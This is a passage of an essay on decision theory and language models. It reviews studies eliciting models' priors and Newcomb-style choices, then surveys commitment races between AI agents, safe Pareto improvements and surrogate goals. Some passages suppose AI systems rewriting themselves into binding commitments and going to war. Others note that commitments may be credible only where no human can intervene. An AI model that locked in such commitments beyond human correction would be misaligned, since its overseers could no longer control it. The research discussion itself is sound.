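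They gave models a series of data, had them continue it many times, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the tests, GPT-4:

| Data | Items in the prompt | Items the model generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones, like coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Most models stayed within the Bayesian range, but GPT-4 often didn't |
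| Zeros and ones | 50 | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

The failures on long continuations are the weakest evidence here. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. It might then fail the test even though it was Bayesian nearly all the time. Falck and colleagues kept most continuations short for this reason. GPT-4's failures on short runs of zeros and ones, the easiest task, are harder to explain away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on this task than the largest GPT-3, perhaps because OpenAI had trained them further to follow instructions. If so, the training that turns a text predictor into a usable agent also moves it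 away from having a prior.

By contrast, the small networks of Mikulik and colleagues matched ideal Bayesian agents almost exactly on the tasks they were trained on. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) concludes that transformers can learn to predict as a Bayesian would, but whether they do depends on their training.

Passing the test wouldn't reveal much about the prior either. Falck and colleagues tried two priors for their reference model, one that gives ones a probability of about 8% and one that gives them 50%. After 50 observations, the ranges of acceptable results differed by only about one part in ten thousand, because the data had again washed out the priors. This makes the test fair to a model with an unusual prior, but the test can't distinguish the two priors, and an updateless agent commits from the prior it had before the observations.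 If Omega asks for $100 after a "one" and the reward in the other case is $50, an agent committing from the 8% prior pays and an agent committing from the 50% prior refuses.

### Drift that stops after a few answers

The models in that study are old, and continuing a string of zeros and ones is an unusual task for them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test with ordinary multiple-choice questions. Because the options are fixed, a researcher can read the model's exact probability for each one instead of estimating it from many samples. The prompt tells the model to answer the same question repeatedly, and each answer is added to the text the model sees before it gives the next.

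On a common-sense question, Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. When Kim and colleagues put five ordinary answers from the same model into the prompt beforehand, most of the drift disappeared. They suggest that the earlier answers give the model a summary of how unsure it is.

This is somewhat better evidence for an implicit prior. But as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a steady average is necessary for the martingale property and doesn't guarantee it, and Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024. Even if later models behave the same way, we would have to choose between the probabilities they give first and the ones they settle on. Suppose a model first gives heads 88% and settles at 93% after answering a few times. In Omega's game with a $1,000 reward, paying is worth $32 at 88% and −$23 at 93%. People normally use a model's first answer,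 but the later ones are more coherent.

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this can shift their probabilities too. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes measuring these shifts by comparing a model's beliefs before and after reasoning, over many questions, and fitting a straight line that predicts the change from the initial belief. For a Bayesian, the slope of the line is zero. If a model tends to go from 70% to 80% and from 30% to 20%, the slope is 0.5, which means its reasoning is entrenching its initial beliefs.

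A slope like that would make it even harder for an updateless agent to choose how long to think before committing. In policy selection, the early beliefs were crude, but more thinking was supposed to improve them. If thinking mainly makes a model more extreme, a later time 0 gives it a more confident prior that is no better informed.

### Feeding a model its own answers

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried to recover the prior itself in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, with a method psychologists use on people. The idea is to pass a learner's guesses back to it as new evidence until the original evidence no longer matters and only the prior is left.

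Suppose a learner believes that 80% of coins are fair and 20% have two heads. An experimenter shows it one toss, and it names a type of coin by sampling from its posterior. The experimenter then tosses a coin of that type, shows the learner the result, and repeats the process. After tails the learner always answers "fair". After heads it answers "fair" two thirds of the time. It therefore answers "fair" with probability 5/6 if its previous answer was "fair", and 2/3 if its previous answer was "two-headed". In the long run it answers "fair" 80% of the time, which matches its prior, whatever its first answer was.

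Zhu and Griffiths did this with GPT-4, running 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity. To find its prior for men's lifespans, they told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live, then picked the next man's age at random between 1 and that answer. The most common values matched those psychologists had found in people. GPT-4 estimated the reigns of the pharaohs more accurately than people, who tend to overestimate them. The method also gave a median year of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

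They checked one set of recovered priors, about how strongly causes produce or prevent their effects, against GPT-4's answers to new questions. The recovered prior usually predicted the answers slightly better than a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that produce an effect, its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, compared with 0.85 for the uniform prior. For preventive causes, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the uniform prior had a slightly smaller typical error.

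For coins, however, GPT-4's chains ended up near 0% or 100% heads, as if it believed that nearly all coins always land the same way. Psychologists had found this pattern in people too, but Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer an explanation that requires no such belief. Suppose a model repeats the proportion it sees, so that 7 heads in 10 tosses leads it to predict 70 in 100. The next ten tosses then come from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. They might include 8 heads, which would lead to a prediction of 80. The number of heads keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. If every chain starts at 7 heads, 70% of them end at all heads and 30% at all tails. Someone who trusted the method would mistake this effect of the procedure for the model's prior.

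To tell the two apart, Cui and Yu vary the starting point. A real prior should emerge from any reasonable start, whereas the false one depends on it. They tested six models on coins:

- GPT-4o-mini's results changed with the starting point, roughly as they would for a model that repeats proportions.
- GPT-4o always ended near all heads, apparently because it avoids predicting zero heads and so can't get stuck at that end. Gemma 2 2B avoided the other end.
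- Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B gave stable results. The two Claude models centred on a fair coin, while Llama favoured coins that seldom land heads.

All six models gave stable results for lifespans, so the method can find something that works like a prior. But a model that has one for lifespans may have none for coins. GPT-4 wasn't among the six, so it's unclear whether its belief in one-sided coins is real.

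Even the stable results don't provide what an updateless agent needs. The researchers recovered each distribution from a separate conversation, but the agent has to judge a policy by one prior that covers lifespans, coins and everything else together. The prompts also gave the model different roles. Cui and Yu told it to imagine taking part in a psychology experiment for the coin, and told it that it was an expert forecaster for lifespans. Some of what they recovered may come from the role, and the model could have a different prior in another role.

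### Whether a model uses the prior it states

Asking a model for its prior would be simpler, but the model might not use the prior it states. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a check in which the researcher has the model make predictions from a series of inputs, then finds the version of a simple formula that best reproduces them. Repeating this gives a range of formulas to compare with the range the model gave when asked directly. The check works only if the model's predictions follow a formula of roughly that kind.

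A mismatch between the odds a model states and the odds it acts on would be a serious problem for designers who wanted to know what it would commit to. They might calculate from its stated odds that it would pay Omega, and then find that it acted on quite different odds.

Stated odds could also vary with the wording. "The coin lands heads" and "the coin does not land tails" describe the same event, so a single prior must give them the same probability. Suppose a model gives 48% to the first and 53% to the second, and Omega's reward equals the payment. An updateless agent that used these figures would agree to pay under the first wording and refuse under the second, so an adversary who knew this could choose the wording that suited it.

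### What models choose in Newcomb-like problems

A prior affects an agent's commitments only if the agent's decision rule uses that prior in an updateless way. Researchers have studied the decision rules of language models mainly through Newcomb's problem and related problems, where an agent's choice is evidence of what a predictor or a similar agent has done. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in December 2024 that models with a better grasp of decision theory, and more capable models generally, were more likely to take only one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* summarises that work and repeats the exercise with models from early 2026.

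Taking one box is weak evidence of how a model decides, because evidential decision theory and every updateless theory recommend it. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* also warns that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

The largest set of such questions is DTBench, from the conceptual reasoning team at Redwood Research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test understanding, and the other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes.

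Anthropic used questions of this kind to assess Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the company's report, the better Anthropic's models understood decision theory, the more their choices agreed with evidential decision theory. Yet when asked directly, Opus 4.7 says it doesn't endorse that theory. This needn't be a contradiction, because evidential decision theory and functional decision theory (FDT) give the same answer to nearly all the questions. FDT is a close relative of UDT in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy or prediction of its own reasoning.

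The questions that matter for commitment are those on which updateful and updateless agents disagree. One of the dataset's authors commented on that review that the dataset contains a few of these, including counterfactual mugging. Emery Cooper later listed 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer, leaving out those that also measured other attitudes. Only two of the 17 depended on the difference between updateful and updateless choice, which is too few to classify the model as either. The dataset's authors have tentative plans to measure updatelessness separately. Developers seem likely to use such a measure if it becomes available, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, again has a section on decision theory.

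Better coverage of the standard problems would still reveal little about a model's prior. The usual version of counterfactual mugging specifies a fair coin, so a model that pays may just be using the odds in the question. Another of the dataset's problems, Parfit's hitchhiker, tests whether a traveller stranded in the desert would keep a commitment to pay for her rescue. A driver will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him once they arrive. An updateless traveller pays, but she would do so from almost any prior that makes the driver a good predictor, because such a driver leaves behind travellers who wouldn't pay.

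### How training and wording change the answers

A model's decision rule may not be stable either. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a post from August 2026, describes training Kimi K2.6 on a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1.

The training program sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. If 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect, each cooperating answer scores about 0.47 and each defecting answer scores 1.6. Training therefore makes defection more common, even though every answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected. The same effect kept a standard learner from paying Omega.

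The training never mentioned decision theory, but after 70 steps of this, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when asked an abstract question. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. According to the post, the set-up is very simplified, and developers are unlikely to train a released model exactly this way.

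The trained model's answers also depended on how the researchers worded the question. When they asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself in this game, the model said yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before training. It never said yes, before or after training, when they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, although LessWrong is known for recommending cooperation. Its written reasoning on the second question tended to arrive at the view that cooperating is rational.

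For comparison, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, and each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. If these models act on that view, they follow a rule that needs a prior, but endorsing the rule doesn't give them one.

### Three priors for the same coin

Varying the reward could reveal a language model's prior, as with the agents trained on Omega's game, but the question would also have to leave out the odds. Suppose Omega asks for $100 after one result of an unfamiliar random process, and the model agrees to pay only if the reward for the other result is at least $300. If the model is choosing as an updateless agent would, it is acting as though the costly result had a prior probability of 300/(300 + 100), or 75%. A model that always refused or always paid would reveal no prior.

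The researcher could compare this figure with the odds the model gives when asked, and with the prediction it makes when continuing a text about the process. The prediction is easy to obtain. The model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so cutting off the prompt just before the result returns the model to an earlier state of belief, which nobody can do with a person. But the prompt can be cut in many places, and each cut gives another candidate for time 0.

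Predictions of text may also be a poor guide to beliefs about the world. People who write about counterfactual mugging nearly always have the coin land so that Omega asks for money, because otherwise there is no dilemma. A model that has learned from their stories may therefore predict that result with great confidence, while correctly stating that a fair coin has even odds. With made-up but plausible figures, the three measures could look like this:

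| Source of the prior | Probability of the costly result | Smallest reward worth a $100 payment | With a $1,000 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model continues the story | 95% | $1,900 | Refuse |
| What it states when asked | 50% | $100 | Pay |
| What would explain its choices | 75% | $300 | Pay |

The last row is the one to use for predicting the model's behaviour, provided the model's choices are consistent enough to fit any prior. In this case, the stated odds look much better for deciding what the model ought to do, because the 95% reflects which stories people like to tell. In an unfamiliar negotiation, though, the model's stated odds might be only a polite guess, and its predictions of what the other side will do might reflect more of what it has learned.

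Developers could try to remove the disagreement through training. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models to make their successive answers more consistent, and found that this greatly reduced the drift without making the answers less accurate. Similar training might make a model's predictions, statements and choices agree. But its developers would have to decide which of these to change, and with $1,000 at stake that decision would determine whether the model pays.

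## Two updateless agents who start from different priors

An updateless rival is harder to deal with than Omega or the normal driver in Alice's game, because it commits from its own prior, which may be incompatible with the first agent's. Omega's beliefs never mattered, and the driver only reacted to Alice's policy.

### Why agents might rush to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) explains why agents might make such commitments too early. His argument concerns consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. They don't care how a situation came about, even if somebody set it up to exploit them.

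Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves, because by then resisting would be worse for them. Concern for reputation usually makes them less willing to give in. A child who hands over his lunch money today can expect to lose it again tomorrow, so he may do better to refuse. But if the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters too little, they give in. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do.

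Each agent learns about the other at its own pace, by observing and by reasoning, and adapts to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. "First" therefore doesn't refer to clock time here. If one agent works out on Thursday that its rival is going to commit on Saturday, it gives way, and the rival wins despite acting later.

Thinking about a rival is therefore risky, because the agent may discover a commitment that it will then give in to, and a rival who foresees this has more reason to make one. But the agent also has a reason to wait, since it will choose better when it knows more. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh this benefit against the risk, but he expects the race to make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. Each agent gains by committing early, even though all of them would be better off if everyone learned more first.

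He compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. When he first heard of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

In his main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Years later they meet, discover the difference and go to war.

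The two standards can recommend very different splits. Suppose two systems are dividing a resource, and the second has no use for more than half of it. Nash bargaining gives each of them 50%. Kalai–Smorodinsky divides the resource in proportion to the most each could get, which is 100% for the first and 50% for the second, so they receive about 67% and 33%. If each system adopts the standard that favours it, their demands add up to about 117%. Both standards are respectable, and a system that had thought only briefly about bargaining might know just one of them.

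Costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that they may be less rare among machines, because a machine can bind itself simply by changing its code, others may find its commitments easier to believe, and some machines may be harder to retaliate against. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI agents. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome. He described his claims as weakly held, though a year later he called the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about.

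### Two priors in a game of Chicken

Suppose two updateless agents play Chicken with Alice's payoffs (0 if only the other yields, −1 if only you yield, and −10 if you crash). Each has its own prior probability that the other will never yield, and commits to daring if that probability is below Alice's threshold of 1/10.

| First agent's prior | Second agent's prior | What they do | What each expected | What each gets |
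|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Both commit to daring | −0.5 and −0.5 | −10 and −10 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | Only the first commits | −0.5 and −1 | 0 and −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Neither commits | −1 and −1 | No crash, and a loss of at most 1 each |

When both agents start with a 0.05 probability that the other will never yield, each follows the best policy by its own prior, and each loses twenty times what it expected to. As they approach each other, each can infer that the other will never yield, but both still act on the 0.05 they started with.

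When the priors are 0.05 and 0.2, the first agent wins because it assigned a lower probability to unyielding rivals, not because it was faster or better informed. It would have won just as easily if, like Alice, it had never considered such rivals.

The threshold is based on the assumption that an agent that doesn't commit always yields. If two uncommitted agents each yielded half the time instead, the threshold would fall to 1/19, or about 0.053. An agent at 0.05 would still be just below it, and so would still commit.

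More accurate priors aren't a simple fix, because the accurate probability that a rival is unyielding depends on everyone else's prior. If all agents start at 0.05, they all commit, so the true proportion of unyielding rivals is 100%, whereas if they all start at 0.2, none commits and the proportion is zero. If their priors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, half of them commit and a quarter of all meetings end in a crash, although no agent thought that more than a fifth of rivals were unyielding.

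No shared standard settles which prior an agent should have. Priors of 0.05 and 0.2 are both coherent. The principle of indifference assigns one half to each of two types of rival. If every agent followed it, none would commit, so an agent that ignored it and committed to daring would win every time.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show that the same thing can happen between agents that read each other's code. In their example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Each person submits a program that reads the other's program and then names a time slot:

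| Slot | Worth to the first person | Worth to the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1, if both programs name it | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2, if both programs name it | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3, if both programs name it | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the first person believes the other's program either always names slot 2, or names slot 2 unless it meets a program that always names slot 1. Always naming slot 1 earns 3 against the flexible program and nothing against the rigid one. Always naming slot 2 earns 1 either way. So insisting on slot 1 is better if the chance of a flexible opponent is above one in three. If the second person reasons the same way about slot 2, they each insist on their own slot and never meet. Reading the code doesn't help, because each person must choose a program before seeing the other's.

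### Soto's doubts and Yudkowsky's reply

Soto's 2024 essay partly responds to a motto he had heard in discussions of conflict between AI systems, that superintelligences will avoid such problems because they will "just be Updateless". He argues that updatelessness still leaves them with a choice, which he later described to Demski as one between being open to exploitation and being stuck with a first guess. Being stuck with a first guess can lead to a crash in Chicken. Each agent has to use its prior to strike a balance, so agents with different priors will strike different balances.

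He doesn't think greater intelligence would obviously help. A Go program that keeps improving finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself, and bargaining between superintelligences seems to him more like playing against a copy. Smarter agents find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more for themselves. Their skill at coordinating might grow faster, but he says that would be an additional assumption.

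He also isn't sure that competition would remove the rash agents. Committing to dare is a risky bet on one's prior, and those who stake everything on such bets tend not to last. But agents that always adapt could lose most of what they have to rivals who exploit them.

Soto ends with some rough probabilities. He considers several hopes about superintelligences:

- Most of them will converge on the same well-defined degree of updatelessness.
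- That degree will be high.
- They will be able to judge trades from roughly the same position of ignorance.
- They will easily reach efficient bargains without falling into commitment races.

He thinks it is a mistake to regard this as very likely (above 80%), and he considers it unlikely (below 50%). These are judgements rather than calculations, and he allows that superintelligences might approach decision theory in a fundamentally different way.

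Yudkowsky objected that the essay made updateless agents sound afraid of information, when in his view updatelessness is what stops information from harming them. He wrote that learning, for an updateless agent, is just responding to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. The agent never needs to stay ignorant, unless some perverse agent punishes it specifically for knowing things.

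Soto agreed and said he had caricatured updateless agents to make the essay easier to follow. Such an agent can learn whatever it likes, but the difficulty is deciding in advance which information its actions should depend on. He also knew of no convincing argument that superintelligences would converge on beliefs or ideas of fairness that let them coordinate.

Soto's answer seems right for the two agents at 0.05. They crash with full knowledge of each other, so that knowledge didn't prevent the crash, although, as Yudkowsky says, it did them no harm. Yudkowsky's point does remove one reason to hurry, because an agent that can trust itself to ignore what it learns about a rival doesn't have to avoid learning it. But the agent still has to decide what to ignore, and it may decide using a poor prior.

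### Making aggressive commitments unprofitable

Yudkowsky argued separately, in the comments on Kokotajlo's post, that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when somebody seems to have committed. Suppose two agents have to divide $10, and the first demands $6 when the second considers $5 fair. Yudkowsky would have the second agent accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns a little less than $5 on average, so the first agent gains nothing by making it, however early it committed.

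Something similar would work in Chicken. Suppose an agent thinks it fair to take turns yielding, so that each side loses 0.5 per meeting on average. It could respond to a rival who always dares by daring back 6% of the time. The rival would then lose 0.6 per meeting on average, so it would do better to take turns. The agent would lose 1.54, which is more than the 1 it would lose by always yielding but far less than it would lose in a certain crash.

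This rule is attractive because a small disagreement about fairness leads to a small loss rather than outright conflict. If one agent sincerely believes that it deserves $6, the deal fails about one time in six. But the rule deters only rivals who expected it when they committed. One commenter pointed out that a rival may have thought at the time that the agent would give in, and may refuse to revise that belief later for fear of losing bargaining power. Such a rival made a bet that was reasonable by its prior but turned out badly.

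Kokotajlo replied that he expects truly rational agents to handle these cases well. He worries about the systems people will actually build, because the standard accounts of rationality an expert might recommend are consequentialist in his sense. Dai was less confident that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

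Kokotajlo has since become more hopeful. If many of the agents one might meet have defences against exploitation, whether from evolution, culture or training, then bullying mostly leads to fights and isn't worth trying. In the Chicken example, this is a reason to put the probability of an unyielding rival above 1/10. This reason for caution is also more stable than the caution of two agents who both put that probability at 0.2, which an exploiter could take advantage of. Rivals who resist out of habit or principle will keep resisting even when everybody else is cautious.

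He also suggests that a young AI system could keep learning but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until it has found bargaining methods with good properties. This would let it improve on its crudest beliefs before it commits. But it would still have to rely on its early beliefs to recognise which thoughts to put off.

### Choosing a policy together

In a discussion with Soto, one reader proposed that agents should look for the best joint policy instead of each choosing its own. In Chicken, they could flip a fair coin to decide who yields, so that each loses 0.5 on average. If the rival has committed to daring, the agent dares back often enough that the rival would have done better by cooperating. In the reader's more detailed version, the agent holds an uncooperative rival to slightly less than the rival would have received under what the agent considers a fair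 deal.

Soto answered that a commitment race could prevent agents from ever getting this far. To find a joint policy, an agent has to think about what the other will do, and under its prior, thinking about this may look more dangerous than committing at once. The plan works if all the agents start out confident enough that the others will do their part. The agents may also have different ideas of fairness, and one might decide to punish others whose ideas aren't close enough to its own. He still thought that agents dealing with each other directly were more likely to succeed with this plan than with most of the hopes on his list.

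In Chicken, whether an agent accepts the coin toss depends on its prior. Each agent loses 0.5 on average by accepting, which is exactly what an agent with a prior of 0.05 expects to lose by committing to dare. An agent with a prior of 0.02 expects to lose only 0.2 by committing, so it turns the coin toss down. The agents most likely to cause a crash see the least reason to accept the coin toss.

### Delaying commitments

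DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

A proposal called Boomerang would deal with this delay by making every commitment provisional at first. Agents register their commitments with a system that they all use, such as a blockchain or an international body, and the rules are roughly these:

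1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period.
2. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision either to keep the commitment or to withdraw it. It opens the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent can't use it to put pressure on others.
3. An agent can make its decision depend on somebody else's only if its own waiting period ends later.

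Suppose one driver commits to daring after one second, and the other does the same after two, before noticing the first driver's commitment. Under ordinary rules, they crash. Under Boomerang, the second driver can submit "withdraw if the first driver keeps her commitment". The first driver can't make her decision depend on his, so both know that he is expected to give way. An extra rule lets them use the remaining time to agree on something better, such as both stopping, with a small payment to the driver who committed first.

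Boomerang would help with hasty commitments that agents make publicly. Its designer thinks the hardest part would be getting everyone to use it and to stop making commitments elsewhere. An updateless agent adds another difficulty, because it doesn't need to register anything. If its prior favours daring regardless, it will seal a decision to keep its commitment, even if it registered second. Boomerang also uses the clock to settle who was first, whereas in Kokotajlo's race an agent can win despite committing later, as long as it hasn't thought about its rival.

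### Committing without looking at the rival

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligences (ASI) would not need to hurry to commit. An agent has to commit before it simulates its rival and reads the rival's commitment, but it can decide when to run the simulation. It can therefore think for as long as it likes about what would be fair, commit to that, and then simulate its rival.

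If both agents do this, their demands may overlap slightly, so the essay adds a graded punishment. Each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it had left for the other, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51% of a pie, each ends up with 47%. More generally, if both demand d per cent, each ends up with 200 − 3d per cent, as long as that is above zero. Each point that both demand beyond 50 lowers each agent's share by three points.

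This leaves DiGiovanni's two systems, which each demand 60%, with 20% each. In the example with the two standards of fairness, the system that demands 67% gets about 33%, and the one that demands 50% gets about 17%. Together they destroy half of the resource, which is better than all-out war but still a serious loss. The essay relies on superintelligences being clever enough to make demands that nearly match.

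Its author soon reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose a rival makes a demand after making itself unable to respond to anything, like a rock with an ultimatum. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to such a rival, provided that the rival made itself unresponsive without knowing about the exception. Adding the exception seems harmless, because it can't have encouraged anyone who didn't know about it. But if agents do add it, rivals can again win by making themselves unresponsive without knowing about it, and the race returns.

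A commenter suggested that refusing the rock might still discourage decision-makers from turning themselves into rocks. The author thought this might work even on a decision-maker too simple to simulate the agent, because it might be able to imagine some simple part of the agent's reasoning. The author became less sure that races end fairly, but still thought graded punishments could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

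### Making a clash less costly

Another approach lets the agents keep their demands and changes what happens when the demands clash. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, and a safe Pareto improvement does this whatever strategies the agents began with. For example, two powers could agree to simulate the war they would otherwise have fought and to honour the result. They don't need to agree on what is fair, or on how likely each was to back down.

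DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé get such improvements from programs that renegotiate. Each program checks that the other also renegotiates, then works out what would happen if both stuck to their original demands. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same replacement, they adopt it. Otherwise they act as they would have without renegotiating. The two people who failed to agree on a meeting could meet in slot 3, which is worth 1 to each.

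The programs might propose different replacements, which would bring back the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes. They prove that, under certain assumptions, players never expect to lose by offering a set large enough to guarantee each player at least the worst payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes are those in which one driver yields, and the worst of these gives a driver −1. Instead of crashing and getting −10 each, the drivers would each lose at most 1, if the game allows such a settlement.

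An agent's prior still affects whether it takes part. The proof assumes that players are certain others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. An agent whose prior leads it to expect rivals to exploit any flexibility could reasonably refuse. DiGiovanni lists this assumption of certainty among those that need more work, along with the assumptions that agents commit independently and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. He also says that the 2024 method needs changing because its unconditional fallback offer encourages exploitation.

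Making clashes less damaging could also encourage agents to demand more. If an agent loses only 1 in a crash, the same as it loses by yielding, then daring loses p on average, where p is the probability that the rival never yields. Daring is then better whenever p is below 1, so two agents who each put p at 0.2, and who would never have crashed before, would both dare. DiGiovanni expects agents to join only if doing so doesn't lead their rivals to demand more. One possible condition is that an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its rival hadn't joined. A stricter one is that it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its rival wouldn't join. He isn't yet sure which condition agents would insist on.

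*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that commitments that depend on each other may be impractical because they require agents to reveal their strategies or source code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, consider promises that others can check only afterwards. They find efficient methods for some cases, but in others it is computationally hard even to decide whether a safe Pareto improvement exists.

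### Threats that harm nobody

Researchers have begun testing surrogate goals, one kind of safe Pareto improvement, on language models. Suppose a competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the business leaves the local market. The owner could make the business's AI negotiator care as much about preventing the competitor from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the negotiator refuses and the competitor carries out that threat, the business is not harmed.

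Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether models would respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and compared four methods:

- explaining surrogate goals in the prompt;
- fine-tuning the model on the responses it gives to ordinary threats;
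- having the model detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat and respond to the translation, with a fresh conversation for each step;
- using the same three steps with a model fine-tuned for the translation.

Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step method worked about equally well, and both did much better than the prompt alone. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Separate conversations matter because a model might be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless, and the competitor would then go back to threatening advertisements.

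The experiment shows that developers can give a model roughly the right behaviour, though it fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a now very old model. It doesn't show whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the method depends on the rival doing both.

DiGiovanni expects advanced systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early systems or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid a system from ever changing its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to ask. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk has started testing whether current models make commitments that unwisely rule out these improvements, but has very few people for this work.

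The order in which a system learns things could matter a lot. If it becomes updateless before it hears of safe Pareto improvements, it is in the same position as Alice when she first thinks of the crazy driver. An open-minded system could still adopt a safe Pareto improvement if its revised prior favoured it, but a closed-minded system would go through with the crash even if its rival offered a deal that would leave both better off.

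## An agent with no definite prior facing a rival

The two agents who crashed in Chicken each gave the other a 5% chance of never yielding. A learned agent may have no such figure. A language model, for example, can state one probability and act on another. Suppose Alice believes only that the chance the driver will never yield is between 2% and 30%, and nothing she knows favours any figure within that range. Committing to dare is then worth between −0.2 and −3, while yielding is worth −1.

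Philosophers call beliefs like Alice's imprecise credences and represent them with sets of probabilities. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, points out that nobody would put the chance of rain at 0.50496847. He thinks most people would agree on reflection that such precision is unreasonable, so the only remaining question is how imprecise to be. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that we should sometimes decline to judge whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or exactly as likely.

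Both focus mainly on altruistic decisions with distant consequences. Work on commitment races usually gives each agent a definite prior, so most arguments about how a range of priors would affect a race are reconstructions, except where a named author makes them.

### Rules for choosing with a range

Alice could pick a number from her range and maximise expected value, but her choice would then depend on an arbitrary pick. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. As the probability moves through that range, the best of six options changes twice. He compares several rules that use the whole range:

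- Maximality rules out an act only if some other act has a higher expected value at every probability in the range.
- E-admissibility allows an act only if it is the best one at some probability in the range.
- Gamma-maximin picks the act whose lowest expected value is highest.
- Gamma-maximax picks the act whose highest expected value is highest.

Another rule, minimax regret, looks at how far each act could fall short of the best alternative. At 30%, daring is worth 2 less than yielding, and at 2%, yielding is worth 0.8 less than daring. Yielding has the smaller possible shortfall, so the rule picks it. The verdicts for Alice's range and two narrower ones are:

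| Rule | 2% to 30% | 2% to 15% | 2% to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either | Either | Dare |
| E-admissibility | Either | Either | Dare |
| Gamma-maximin | Yield | Yield | Dare |
| Gamma-maximax | Dare | Dare | Dare |
| Minimax regret | Yield | Dare | Dare |

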